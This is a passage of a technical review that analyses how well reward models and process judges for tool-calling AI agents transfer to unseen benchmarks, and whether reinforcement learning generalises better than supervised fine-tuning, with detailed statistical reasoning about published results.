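Li, Yao and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning tends to overfit, meaning that the model picks up patterns that hold only for its training data. The ToolSandbox scores fit this reading, since both supervised models improve there by 40 points or more. The BFCL scores fit it less well, because a model that had overfitted to both training benchmarks should do well on new pairs from both. Base was trained on 243 BFCL pairs but scores 47.7% on new ones, no better than guessing. CoT scores 57.7%, or 64 correct answers out of 111, and guessing would do at least that well about 6% of the time. Base seems to have learned something about ToolSandbox and very little about BFCL.

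### How many pairs are behind each change

Converting the percentages back to numbers of pairs makes it easier to see how much evidence there is.

| Model | Correct on GTA (of 118) | Correct on ToolTalk (of 86) | Both (of 204) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 75 | 57 | 132 |
| ToolPRM-Base | 45 | 56 | 101 |
| ToolPRM-CoT | 65 | 49 | 114 |
| ToolPRM-GRPO | 100 | 63 | 163 |

The GRPO-trained model judges 25 more pairs correctly than the untrained model on GTA and 6 more on ToolTalk. Both models judged the same pairs, so the strength of the evidence for a gain depends on how many verdicts changed from wrong to right and how many changed from right to wrong. The totals give only the difference between these two counts, but they also limit how large the counts can be. On GTA, the evidence is weakest if the trained model corrected all 43 of the untrained model's mistakes and made 18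 new ones. Even then, if changes in either direction were equally likely, a difference this large would occur only about once in 500 times.

On ToolTalk, by contrast, the gain is probably within sampling error. GRPO corrected six more pairs than it spoiled. If it corrected six and spoiled none, chance would produce a result that lopsided about 3% of the time, which just passes the usual 5% threshold. If it corrected seven and spoiled one, the figure rises to 7%. Training that changed so many verdicts on GTA probably spoiled at least one on ToolTalk. Treating the two scores as independent samples gives a similar answer, since the true change could plausibly range from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 21.

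The losses are just as uneven. Base loses 30 pairs on GTA, also more than chance would likely explain, and one on ToolTalk. CoT loses 10 on GTA and 8 on ToolTalk, and neither loss alone is clearly more than chance. The evidence that the reinforcement-trained judge transfers and the supervised one doesn't therefore comes mainly from GTA.

Sampling error is only part of the uncertainty. If several pairs come from the same task, the test sets contain less independent evidence than their sizes imply. Training is also partly random, for example in the order of the examples and the answers that GRPO samples, so a second run could produce a noticeably different judge. Li, Yao and colleagues report no repeated runs. All 12 scores for the trained models correspond to whole numbers of test pairs, which suggests that each model had one run and one test, because averages over several runs would usually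 give fractions.

Without any of this training, Qwen3-14B, which has three and a half times as many parameters as the small model, scores 74.6% on GTA and 80.1% on ToolTalk. Its average of 77.4% is close to the small model's 79.0% after GRPO training. Training made the small model about as good as the larger one on unfamiliar benchmarks, and the small model is cheaper to run. But a developer who can afford the larger model would get a similar average without collecting any pairs.

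### The lead over commercial models

GRPO has the highest average in the comparison, 3.5 points above Claude Haiku 4.5. This lead comes entirely from BFCL, where GRPO scores at least 40 points more than each of the three commercial models. Without BFCL, the commercial models average 84% to 85% and GRPO averages 76%.

The strong general models are also ahead on the two benchmarks that test transfer. Claude Haiku 4.5 averages 92.3% on GTA and ToolTalk, Gemini 2.5 Flash 88.4% and GPT-5 84.9%, against 79.0% for GRPO. Not all of these leads are secure, since GPT-5 beats GRPO by only three pairs on GTA. Still, these results give no evidence that a small specialised judge is better than a strong general one on tools that neither has trained on.

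On BFCL, GPT-5 scores 44.1%, Claude Haiku 4.5 scores 45.9% and Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 40.8%, all below the 50% expected from guessing. With 111 pairs, any one of these scores could be bad luck, though only just in Gemini's case. But 13 of the 14 models that had not trained on ToolPRMBench's pairs score below 50% on BFCL, and the 14 average 40.8%. Luck is a poor explanation for this, even though the models probably share many mistakes and so don't count as 14 separate pieces of evidence.

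Larger models don't do better on these pairs either, although they do on the other three sets:

| Untrained model | GTA | ToolTalk | ToolSandbox | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.8% | 50.0% | 38.1% | 36.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.5% | 66.2% | 37.8% | 30.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.1% | 68.6% | 45.0% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.6% | 80.1% | 62.1% | 35.2% |

A judge that merely lacked some information would score about 50%. A judge that scores well below that must be biased towards the action labelled wrong. There are several possible explanations, but all are inferences because nobody has published a pair-by-pair analysis of this subset.

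One possible explanation is that BFCL's simulated tools don't follow the usual conventions. In the file-copying case from the first section, `cp` with a path looks right to anyone who knows Unix. If many BFCL pairs are like this, general models may follow the usual conventions, while a judge trained on 243 BFCL pairs learns the local rules. But the general models also see the tool descriptions. Models as strong as GPT-5 should be able to read a restriction and apply it, and GPT-5 scores 83.7% on ToolSandbox, which has hidden dependencies of its own.

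BFCL's grading conventions might also be responsible. According to *CAREFUL-Bench*, BFCL scripts the user's messages in advance, so the user never answers the agent's questions. If the agent asks something and waits, it fails the turn whenever the reference makes a call in that turn. In the basic multi-turn category, 322 of the 734 reference turns include at least one call that *CAREFUL-Bench* classes as destructive, and no turn in any category rewards the agent for asking permission. If some pairs compare a sensible question with an immediate call, the call would be labelled as the better response, and a cautious judge that preferred the question would be marked wrong. How much this matters depends on how many of the 111 pairs involve a question.

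Wrong reference answers are a third candidate. *Asking Earns Nothing* (2026), another study of BFCL's multi-turn tasks, excluded 31 items because of bad answer keys. In 22 of them the reference contained an objective error, such as a tweet without the quotation marks that were in a text the user wanted sent "exactly as it is". Errors of this sort would lower a good judge's score, but there would have to be a great many of them. Let $a$ be the judge's true accuracy and $f$ the share of pairs with reversed labels. Its measured score is then

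$$q = a(1-f) + (1-a)f.$$

The three commercial models average about 88.5% on GTA and ToolTalk and 43.6% on BFCL. If their true accuracy were the same on BFCL, about 58% of the BFCL labels would have to be reversed, far more than the list of bad keys suggests. That rate also conflicts with the human check. If the 100 checked pairs were spread across the benchmarks in proportion to their size, about 36 came from BFCL, and the reversed labels would have caused about 21 disagreements instead of 4.

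Two of the three language models that verified the labels are either among the commercial models in the table or closely related to them. If they accepted the labels as verifiers, it is strange that they, or closely related models, reject so many of them as judges. They may have had more information when verifying. The annotating model's record for BFCL includes the reference answer and the errors that the agent's calls produced, which the judge isn't given. A verifier with that record could confirm a label that it would not have reached without it. The human checkers may also have had this information.

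Results with human labels suggest that GPT-5's low BFCL score in ToolPRMBench has more to do with how the pairs were built than with BFCL's tasks. GPT-5 scores about 40 points lower on BFCL than on the other three benchmarks in ToolPRMBench. In *AgentProcessBench*, GPT-5.2 without extended thinking correctly handles the first error in 52.8% of BFCL trajectories, close to its 54.4% on GAIA and 56.4% on τ²-Bench. The comparison is loose because labelling every step is a different task from choosing between two actions.

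GRPO's 86.4% on BFCL shows that the labels follow a pattern a small model can learn, but not whether that pattern is correct tool use or a convention of the dataset. A human review could settle this. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) audits BFCL and three other tool benchmarks by having annotators inspect each trajectory, the changes of state and the final outcome, and comparing their verdict with the benchmark's. Reviewing 111 pairs this way would be a modest job, but no one has yet done it.

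### A second change between training and testing

The held-out pairs involve new tools and probably a different labelling method, though the evidence for a different method is indirect. The published instructions for annotating failed runs cover BFCL and ToolSandbox, so both training sets include online sampling. For the held-out sets, the main evidence is the kind of reference material available.

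GTA supplies a correct dialogue for every task. According to *PAIR* (2026), which trains agents on GTA, the benchmark's evaluator first looks up an agent's tool calls in stored results from that dialogue and runs the real tools only as a fallback. ToolTalk also has correct trajectories, and Li, Yao and colleagues inserted errors into them for a separate synthetic-data experiment. ToolSandbox instead defines milestones to reach and events that must not occur, which makes it harder to use for offline sampling.

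| Benchmark | Reference material | Likely source of the pairs | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | Correct calls for each turn | Online, perhaps offline too | Training and testing |
| ToolSandbox | Milestones and forbidden events | Online | Training and testing |
| GTA | A correct dialogue for each task | Offline | Testing only |
| ToolTalk | Correct trajectories | Offline | Testing only |

In an online pair, the annotating language model writes the correct action, whereas in an offline pair, the correct action comes from the benchmark's reference answer and a language model writes only the wrong one. A judge trained on online pairs could learn to prefer the annotating model's way of writing a call. On GTA, where the model-written action is the wrong one, that preference might lead the judge to choose it.

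This would explain why Base does worse than guessing on GTA. Base scores 38.1% on 118 pairs, and guessing would score that low less than 1% of the time, so Base seems to be following a cue that favours the wrong response. But if ToolTalk's pairs are also offline, Base should do worse than guessing there too, and it loses only one pair. The cue may be specific to GTA, or the explanation may be wrong.

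The untrained models' scores also suggest that the two groups of pairs differ in more than their tools. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B score between 63% and 69% on GTA and ToolTalk, but at most 45% on BFCL and ToolSandbox. Memorisation could contribute to this gap. GTA's reference answers have been public since 2024 and ToolTalk's since 2023, so the models may have been trained on some of them, but they cannot have been trained on corrections that an annotating model wrote later for ToolPRMBench.

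If the labelling method did change, GRPO's gain on GTA is more impressive, because the judge handled both new tools and a new kind of pair. The supervised models' failure is harder to interpret, though. They may have failed because the tools were unfamiliar, which would matter to any developer who adds a tool, or because the pairs were built differently, which would matter mostly to people who build benchmarks. Training a judge on online BFCL pairs and testing it on offline BFCL pairs would separate these explanations, since only the labelling method would change.

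## Does broader training data carry over further?

Li, Yao and colleagues trained their judges on 542 pairs from only two benchmarks, so the judges had little chance to learn what different tools have in common. Other teams have trained reward models on 10,000 to 180,000 examples. These models usually improve the choice of tool calls on benchmarks they were not trained on, and they help most when the task is short and the agent is weak. But in multi-turn tasks, one of these models made some good agents worse.

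The tests also vary in how much they differ from the training data. Some use new tools, new requests and a new agent making the mistakes, while others change only the questions and keep the same search engine.

### New tools in short tasks

Agarwal and colleagues trained their ToolRM on 180,000 preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss and no reinforcement learning. Of these pairs, 85,000 come from single-turn requests, 85,000 from multi-turn conversations, and 10,000 from requests that the agent lacks the information to fulfil. They trained versions with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, each for one pass through the data.

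In the best-of-n test, the agent generated 32 outputs per request and the reward model selected the one it scored highest. The baseline was greedy decoding, where the agent gives a single answer by always picking the most probable next token. With the 14B version selecting, Qwen3-0.6B's average over five benchmarks (two levels of API-Bank, ToolAlpaca, NexusRaven and SealTools) rose from 39.5% to 64.4%. Qwen3-32B scores 63.8% with greedy decoding, so selection brought the 0.6B agent level with one more than 50 times its size. However, this requires the small agent to generate 32 outputs for each request and a 14B model to read them all.

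The gains shrink as the agent improves. Qwen3-8B gained 6.8 points and reached 70.5%. The 32B model in Salesforce's xLAM-2 series, which specialises in function calling, gained only 2.1 points. A strong agent makes fewer mistakes for the reward model to correct, and the reward model can't help when all 32 attempts are wrong.

Best-of-32 is a fairly demanding test of transfer, because none of the wrong calls in the training data came from Qwen3 or xLAM-2, and the requests come from different datasets. However, all five benchmarks use the same standard of correctness as the training labels, accepting an output only if its function names and arguments exactly match the reference. These results therefore don't show how well the model performs when several different calls would fulfil the request.

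FC-RewardBench is closer to the training data. The 7B and 14B versions beat every other judge on it, and even the 1.5B version beat gpt-oss-120b. The benchmark's requests are new to the reward model, but 1,088 of its 1,500 wrong calls (73%) come from Qwen2.5 and Granite models that also supplied many wrong calls for training.

Li, Tu and colleagues trained their ToolRM with GRPO on fewer pairs, about 30,000, but drew them from seven datasets. They excluded BFCL from the training data and tested on TRBench-BFCL, where their best model, trained from Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, rose from 57.6% to 71.9%. Three other Qwen3 models gained 7.2 to 9.5 points with the same training.

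After training, the best model judged 426 more of the 2,983 pairs correctly. About 80% of this gain comes from the multi-turn and "live multiple" tasks, where general judges struggle most.

Part of the gain may come from steadier verdicts rather than a better understanding of new tools, since the judge has to be right with each pair shown in both orders. If it guesses when unsure, its accuracy with each pair shown once would rise from about 72% to 81%, a gain of 9.5 points instead of 14.3.

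Two of the seven models that supplied wrong answers for this test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also produced candidate answers for the training data, so the mistakes are not entirely new here either. The overlap matters less than in FC-RewardBench, since the test also includes errors from models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 that did not contribute to the training data.

Li, Tu and colleagues also tested their reward model on 823 tasks from ACEBench, another tool-use benchmark. For each task, the model chose one of up to 16 candidates produced by a small Qwen3 agent. This raised accuracy by 3.2 points over no selection, but the untrained judge alone raised it by about 1.9. Training added the other 1.3 points, or about 11 tasks. If each judge had one run, a difference that small would be convincing only if the two judges' choices led to different results on about 25 tasks or fewer.

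In a second ACEBench test, the reward model criticised the agent's answer and the agent then revised it. The model had been trained to compare answers, but here it saw only one. The revised answers were 11.4 points more accurate than the agent's first answers, but only 2.0 points more accurate than revisions guided by the untrained critic. The clearer benefit was shorter output, with the trained critic writing 1,111 tokens on average, against 3,211 for the untrained one.

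### Multi-turn tasks

Agarwal and colleagues tested selection with their 14B ToolRM on nine agents. It helped all nine on BFCL's single-turn tasks, but on multi-turn tasks it helped five and hurt four. The table orders the agents by their multi-turn accuracy without selection, and its last column gives the change on single-turn requests from real users.

| Agent | Multi-turn, greedy | Multi-turn, best of 32 | Change in points | Single-turn change in points |
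|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10.25% | 14.12% | +3.9 | +8.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 17.75% | 22.75% | +5.0 | +3.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.38% | 31.50% | +5.1 | +2.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.75% | 34.25% | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| xLAM-2-1B | 35.12% | 34.25% | −0.9 | +6.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.25% | 39.62% | +1.4 | +1.4 |
| xLAM-2-3B | 52.75% | 51.62% | −1.1 | +2.5 |
| xLAM-2-32B | 65.25% | 63.25% | −2.0 | +2.1 |
| xLAM-2-8B | 67.00% | 61.62% | −5.4 | +4.7 |

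BFCL has 800 multi-turn tasks, so xLAM-2-8B's loss amounts to 43 tasks. The other three losses amount to 7, 9 and 16 tasks and could easily be chance, especially as the 800 tasks reuse 200 conversations. The 7B version of the reward model also lowered the scores of all four xLAM-2 models and of Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B.

All the losses with the 14B version are in the xLAM-2 series, so one possible cause is that the reward model hasn't learned to recognise these agents' mistakes. Neither xLAM-2 nor Qwen3 is in the training data, but Qwen3's mistakes may be more like the training errors, because five of the 11 models that supplied those errors belong to the older Qwen2.5 series. The reward model also started from Qwen2.5.

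This can't be the whole explanation. The same reward model improved xLAM-2-8B's single-turn calls by 4.7 points, so it can judge that agent's work reasonably well. The two series also differ little among agents with similar starting accuracy. Qwen3-14B, xLAM-2-1B and Qwen3-32B all start between 33% and 39%, and selection changes their accuracy by at most 1.4 points. An agent's starting accuracy seems to matter more than its series, but the two are hard to separate because every agent above 50% is an xLAM-2 model.

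Longer interactions are a more plausible cause. The reward model scores one call at a time, so in a multi-turn task it probably makes many selections in a row. If a task requires ten correct calls, an agent that gets each one right 96% of the time will succeed in 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%, of attempts. If selection lowers the accuracy of each call to 95%, the agent will succeed in about 60%. A one-point loss in accuracy per call can therefore produce a drop slightly larger than xLAM-2-8B's.

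During training, the earlier calls in a conversation came from a fixed dataset, but in use they come from the agent and include any wrong calls the reward model selected. The grading also differs, since the training labels were based on agreement with a reference call, which BFCL's multi-turn grading doesn't require.

A bias towards making calls may add to the problem. Agarwal and colleagues counted the errors of Qwen3-1.7B on single-turn tasks before and after selection. Total errors fell from 742 to 573, but calls made when none was appropriate rose from 185 to 210, probably because only 6% of the training pairs come from the dataset of requests that the agent should not try to fulfil. In BFCL's multi-turn tasks, the agent sometimes has to wait for a missing tool or argument, and it always has to stop calling tools at the end of a turn. A reward model biased towards calls would make a well-behaved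 agent act too soon. Separate scores for the four multi-turn categories would test this explanation, because the harm should be greatest where a tool or argument is missing.

The reward model may also have chosen better than chance and still lost to greedy decoding. Sampling 32 varied outputs usually yields some that are worse than the agent's greedy answer, and a selector has to make up for that before it produces any gain. *Reward Engine* (2026) compares its selector with a random choice and a perfect choice among the same candidates. On two agent benchmarks, the selector closed 26% and 39% of the gap between random and perfect choice. That study doesn't test transfer to new benchmarks, but the same comparison on BFCL would show how much of xLAM-2-8B's loss comes from sampling and how much from bad selection.

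Selection can also fail in multi-turn tasks when the selector is a general language model rather than a specialised reward model. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), a general model picked among five candidates on τ²-Bench. GPT-4o, as the agent, scored 48.7% alone and 47.3% with the selector. A second version of the selector raised this to 52.5%, so a small loss may be due more to how the developer set up the selector than to multi-turn tasks in general.

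Li, Tu and colleagues' best model rose from 33.5% to 52.1% with training on the 495 multi-turn pairs in TRBench-BFCL, a gain of 92 pairs. It had trained on single steps, while these pairs compare all the calls in a turn, so the gain carried over to a new format as well as to new tools. InternLM2-7B-Reward and Skywork-Reward scored higher, at about 60%, but they don't have to choose correctly with each pair shown in both orders, as Li, Tu and colleagues' model does. If each pair were shown once, that model's accuracy could be anywhere from 52% to 76%, so it may be ahead of them or behind.

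This gain is compatible with the losses on BFCL. In TRBench-BFCL, the judge compares two finished turns, and its choice doesn't affect what happens next. In a live task, a selector's choices affect the options it gets later. Li, Tu and colleagues did not test their model that way on BFCL.

### New questions and new agents with the same tools

A reward model can also be applied to new tasks that involve no new tools. In *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a process reward model, TRM, to score search queries. They trained the main version on 10,000 trajectories in which the agent answered questions from the HotpotQA and NQ datasets. TRM gives the probability that each call was both necessary and well made.

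Ma and colleagues choose among whole trajectories by multiplying each trajectory's scores for all its calls and its final answer. They tested this on new questions from HotpotQA and on 2WikiMultiHopQA, which supplied no training questions. The agent Search-R1 produced up to five candidate trajectories per question. The TRMs in the table all trained on 10,000 trajectories.

| Selection among five candidates | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA (held out) |
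|---|---|---|
| No selection (one candidate) | 24.5% | 11.7% |
| Majority vote | 25.3% | 10.6% |
| TRM, 0.5B | 24.9% | 13.2% |
| TRM, 1.5B | 30.7% | 16.7% |
| TRM, 3B | 32.9% | 17.7% |
| TRM, 7B | 28.9% | 15.7% |
| Perfect choice | 37.5% | 20.3% |

The 3B model gained 8.4 points on HotpotQA and 5.9 on the held-out dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA, where there was less to gain. On HotpotQA, it closed 64% of the gap between using a single candidate and always choosing the best one. On 2WikiMultiHopQA it closed 70%, so by this measure it did no worse on the held-out dataset.

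But the shift was small, because both datasets contain questions that require combining several facts, and the agent answers them with the same kind of search. TRM didn't have to read an unfamiliar schema or learn what a new tool does. The change of agent was probably harder, because DeepSeek-R1 had produced the training trajectories and Search-R1 produced the test candidates. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from judging tool calls, since the product includes the final-answer score. Selecting by that score alone would show how much the tool-call scores add.

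Ma and colleagues report generating the candidates at a temperature of 0, which is puzzling because that setting normally makes a model repeat the same answer. The candidates must have differed, because always choosing the best of five gives much better results than taking a single one. The source of the variation matters because the amount of variation limits how much a reward model can help.

*ToolComp* tests a different change, from one agent to another. Nath, Raja and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI built a benchmark of 485 questions that need several tools in sequence, such as a web search followed by a calculation. They trained an outcome reward model and several process reward models, all starting from Llama-3.1-8B. Each reward model then chose the best of 30 trajectories, first from the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B and then from a version fine-tuned for these tasks.

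The best process model reached 42.7% with the ordinary agent, compared with 23.9% for the outcome model. The process model reached 60.3% with the fine-tuned agent, about 11 points ahead of the outcome model. Nath and colleagues conclude that process models generalise significantly better.

The result depends heavily on how the process model's step scores become one score for the trajectory. Consider an agent that makes a faulty call, corrects it and finishes the task, and suppose the three steps score 0.1, 0.8 and 0.95. The minimum is 0.1, the average is about 0.62, the product is about 0.08 and the maximum is 0.95. Only the maximum ignores the mistake completely, which is appropriate if the final answer is all that counts. With the fine-tuned agent, Nath and colleagues got these results:

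| How the step scores are combined | Accuracy of the selected trajectories |
|---|---|
| Maximum | 60.3% |
| Average | 25.7% |
| Minimum | 23.7% |
| Product | 23.1% |

The outcome model scored about 49%, below the process model under one rule and well above it under the other three. The highest-scoring step tends to come late in the trajectory, where it better indicates whether the agent succeeded. Under the maximum rule, the process model may therefore largely be judging the outcome.

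The comparison also favoured the process models. Nath and colleagues tried four ways of labelling steps, with accuracies from 45.7% to 60.3%, and four ways of combining scores. They then compared the best result on *ToolComp* with a single outcome model. Choosing the settings on separate questions would have made the comparison fairer.

Both agents were connected to the reward models' training data. The ordinary Llama model generated the trajectories in that data, and the fine-tuned version was trained on the preferred ones. The team also used the same method to create the training and benchmark questions. *ToolComp* therefore shows how process and outcome models handle a stronger version of a known agent, but gives little evidence about how they handle new tools or an agent from another developer.

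The rule for combining step scores may also fail to carry over. Multiplying them worked well for Ma and colleagues, whose agent could search at most three times per question, but was the worst choice on *ToolComp*. A product penalises length even if every step is good. Three steps that each score 0.9 give 0.73, and ten give 0.35. A developer who moves a process reward model to longer tasks may need to change the rule even if the model still scores each step correctly.

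### Breadth, quantity and model size

None of these studies isolates the effect of breadth. That would require training one model on 30,000 pairs from a single dataset and another on 30,000 pairs from several, with tasks of equal difficulty. The nearest evidence comes from Li, Tu and colleagues, who compared their selection of pairs with a random sample of the same size. Their method balances the seven sources, includes both large and small differences in quality between the two answers, and favours complex tasks. The model trained on their selection scored 71.9% on TRBench-BFCL, against 67.2% for the one trained on the random sample.

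Random sampling thus provides about two thirds of the gain over the untrained model. The remaining 4.6 points could come from the balance of sources or from harder tasks. Complexity, which Li, Tu and colleagues measure as the number of calls plus arguments in the reference answer, averages 5.8 in their selection and 4.4 in the random sample.

More data didn't always help. With training sets ranging from 10,000 to 40,000 pairs, the model did best at 30,000. The method selects the most complex tasks first, so the 40,000-pair set covered more tasks but their average complexity was lower. Adding easy pairs may therefore help little, even if they introduce new tools.

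The effect of model size also depends on the training. In the TRM study, the 1.5B and 3B models beat the 7B model on both datasets. Ma and colleagues suggest that the 7B model overfitted to the 10,000 trajectories, which is plausible because the training went through them ten times. However, the 7B model's problem was not specific to unfamiliar questions, since it trailed the 3B model by more on HotpotQA, which supplied training questions, than on the held-out dataset.

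Chance may also partly explain the 7B model's deficit of two to four points. When Ma and colleagues increased the 3B model's training data from 1,000 to 2,000 trajectories, its HotpotQA score fell from 31.0% to 28.8%, then rose again with more data. If scores can shift by two points for no clear reason, repeated training runs are needed to confirm the 7B model's deficit.

Agarwal and colleagues, who trained for one pass over a much larger dataset, got better results with larger models. Their 14B model beat their 7B model on BFCL overall with all nine agents, though usually by less than a point. A developer with only 10,000 labelled trajectories has some reason to try a small reward model first, but the TRM result is not evidence that large ones transfer worse when they have enough training data.

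## Does reinforcement learning make reward models more robust than supervised training?

Agarwal and colleagues found that a reward model can transfer usefully to new tools without reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning might still improve transfer. The most direct comparison for tool use is in ToolPRMBench, where the judge that Li, Yao and colleagues trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, gained 21.8% on the held-out benchmarks, while the two supervised judges lost 20.4% and 13.6%.

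Experiments on other tasks give some reason to expect that reinforcement learning makes reward models more robust than supervised training does, mainly because it trains a model on text the model wrote itself. But developers can give supervised training much of the same advantage, and the ToolPRMBench models differ in too many ways to attribute any difference in robustness to the training algorithm.

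### Changing the rules after training

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) provide the best-known evidence for reinforcement learning in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model that reads text and images, on a card game and a navigation task, then changed the rules.

In the card game, the model must combine the numbers on four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the held-out version. In the navigation task, the model answers with compass directions during training, but with relative directions, such as left and right, in the held-out version. Both methods started from the same checkpoint (a saved state of the model), which had already been given some SFT so that it would answer in the right format.

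| Held-out task | Starting checkpoint | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The card-game figures are the share of games solved, and the navigation figures are the share of correct steps. In all four cases, reinforcement learning improved the result while SFT made it worse. Chu and colleagues plotted both methods against the computation used, so a longer training run does not explain the difference.

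The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% is less relevant to reward models than it looks. A model that keeps answering "north" when the new rules require "left" will get almost every step wrong, even if it can still work out the route. A judge that chooses between two actions has the same two possible answers on every benchmark, so it can't fail this way. The card game is a closer parallel, because the model has to apply a changed rule to a familiar kind of problem, much as a judge has to apply an unfamiliar tool description. Reinforcement learning improved results on the card game by only 3.0 and 3.5 points.

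### Learning from its own answers

SFT raises the probability of every token in a target text. If the model gives the next target token a probability of $p$, training pushes up that token's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) in proportion to $1-p$. The push is therefore about ten times as large for a token with a probability of 0.01 as for one with a probability of 0.9.

Supervised training changes a model most where the target text differs most from what the model would have written. For ToolPRM-CoT, which learned from GPT-5-mini's rationales, some of these differences concern the tools and others are only GPT-5-mini's phrasing habits, but the training loss treats both alike. In GRPO, the model samples its own reasoning, so training rarely reinforces phrases it would hardly ever use.

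In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic, and found that reinforcement learning damaged the models' other abilities less than SFT did. The benefit came from training on the model's own outputs, not from the KL penalty or the way the algorithm calculates advantages. SFT on text that the model had recently generated also reduced the damage, which supports this explanation and means that developers can limit the damage this way without reinforcement learning.

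### Rewarding only the verdict

GRPO rewards any reasoning that ends in the right verdict, so the judge can learn any way of checking a call that works. If one sampled response compares the arguments with the schema and another looks at the result of the previous call, both earn the reward when they choose correctly. ToolPRM-CoT instead learns to imitate a single rationale for each pair.

This freedom matters only if the judge reasons before it answers. Suppose it outputs only the number of its chosen action and gives the correct one probability $p$. SFT raises the score of the correct answer in proportion to $1-p$. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer raises it in proportion to $p(1-p)$ on average. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes this to about $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for large groups. At $p = 0.6$, the three values are 0.40, 0.24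 and 0.49. All three methods raise the score of the same answer, so there is no obvious reason why reinforcement learning should teach such a judge a different rule from SFT.

Li, Yao and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning makes a judge rely less on spurious correlations, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with correctness. The reward alone can't do this, because a judge that only recognises the annotating model's style earns the full reward wherever that model wrote the better action. Reinforcement learning would help only if the judge's reasoning tended to depend on the tools rather than the style. A test set in which the style favours the wrong action would show which of the two the judge relies on.

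### Staying close to the starting point

A model that changes less during training should lose fewer of its existing abilities. Researchers measure the change with KL divergence, which compares the probabilities a model gives before and after training. For a judge that gives the correct action a probability of $q$ before training and $p$ afterwards, the divergence is

$$D = q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

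If $q$ is 0.6, training the judge up to 0.9 gives a divergence of 0.31, and training it up to 0.99 gives 1.18. If the judge always takes the more probable action, it picks the correct one in both cases, but the divergence is almost four times as large in the second.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the original model because it can only reinforce answers the model already gives sometimes. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and tested it on unrelated benchmarks. When reinforcement learning and supervised training reached the same accuracy on the new task, the model trained with reinforcement learning had forgotten less.

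The KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language-model experiments. In the small experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues could also work out which correct answers would move the model least. SFT on those answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so how far the model moves seems to matter more than the algorithm.

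This could explain much of the supervised judges' failure in ToolPRMBench. The untrained Qwen3-4B judged 75 of GTA's 118 pairs correctly and ToolPRM-Base only 45, so training seems to have damaged an ability the model already had. But staying close to the starting point can't explain why the GRPO model rose to 100, because an unchanged model would still score 75. The extra 25 pairs require some new skill or better use of an old one, and *RL's Razor* measures neither.

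### Better supervised training

Several researchers have since questioned whether the weakness lies in SFT itself or in how people usually do it. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested the same card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes to marked squares. They found that much of the failure came from training with one fixed set of instructions. A model can ignore instructions that never change and still get every training example right, so it keeps ignoring them when the rules change.

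Varying the instructions during training largely removed this problem. This helped less with harder versions of the tasks, such as larger Sokoban boards or games with five cards, but training on worked reasoning instead of answers alone helped there. With both changes, SFT matched or beat the reinforcement-learning baselines.

The ToolPRMBench judges could have taken similar shortcuts. The same tools keep coming up in BFCL, so a judge could learn which actions tend to be right without reading the tool descriptions. Li, Yao and colleagues didn't vary the descriptions or the prompt, so their experiment shows how SFT performs on narrow data.

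Another option is to change the training loss. In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) multiply the loss for each token by the probability that the model gives it. This reduces the size of the gradient on the token's logit from $1-p$ to $p(1-p)$. For a token with a probability of 0.01, it drops from 0.99 to about 0.01, so a surprising phrase in the target text has little effect. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics with both versions. Ordinary SFT raised its average score on several mathematics benchmarks by about 2.7 points, compared with about 15.7 for the modified version.

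The change has a drawback for tool use, because the surprising token is sometimes the one the judge most needs to learn. For example, BFCL's file system requires the judge to reject `cp` with a path. A model familiar with Unix may give very little probability to a rationale that does so, and the modified loss would then barely teach it the rule. Reinforcement learning has a similar weakness, because it can't reinforce the right verdict if the judge never samples it.

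The length of the supervised stage matters too. In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained two models on the card game with SFT and then with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy under the changed rules from 9.0% to 15.4% for an 11B Llama model and from 17.1% to 19.7% for a 7B Qwen model. They interpret this largely as recovery of accuracy that the models had lost during SFT. When SFT had badly overfitted a model, reinforcement learning could not fully restore its accuracy.

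Most of this evidence comes from puzzles and mathematics, where the model must produce an answer, whereas a judge only has to recognise a correct one. It still refutes the simple claim that SFT memorises and reinforcement learning generalises. SFT does badly when the data are narrow, the target text is unlike the model's own and training goes on too long. ToolPRMBench's data are narrow, and ToolPRM-CoT's target text is probably unlike the model's own.

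### What differed between the ToolPRMBench judges

ToolPRM-GRPO went through SFT before reinforcement learning, but Li, Yao and colleagues don't specify whether this was the SFT used for ToolPRM-Base or for ToolPRM-CoT. ToolPRM-GRPO has the same evaluation prompt as ToolPRM-Base, while ToolPRM-CoT has a different one, which suggests it was the SFT used for ToolPRM-Base.

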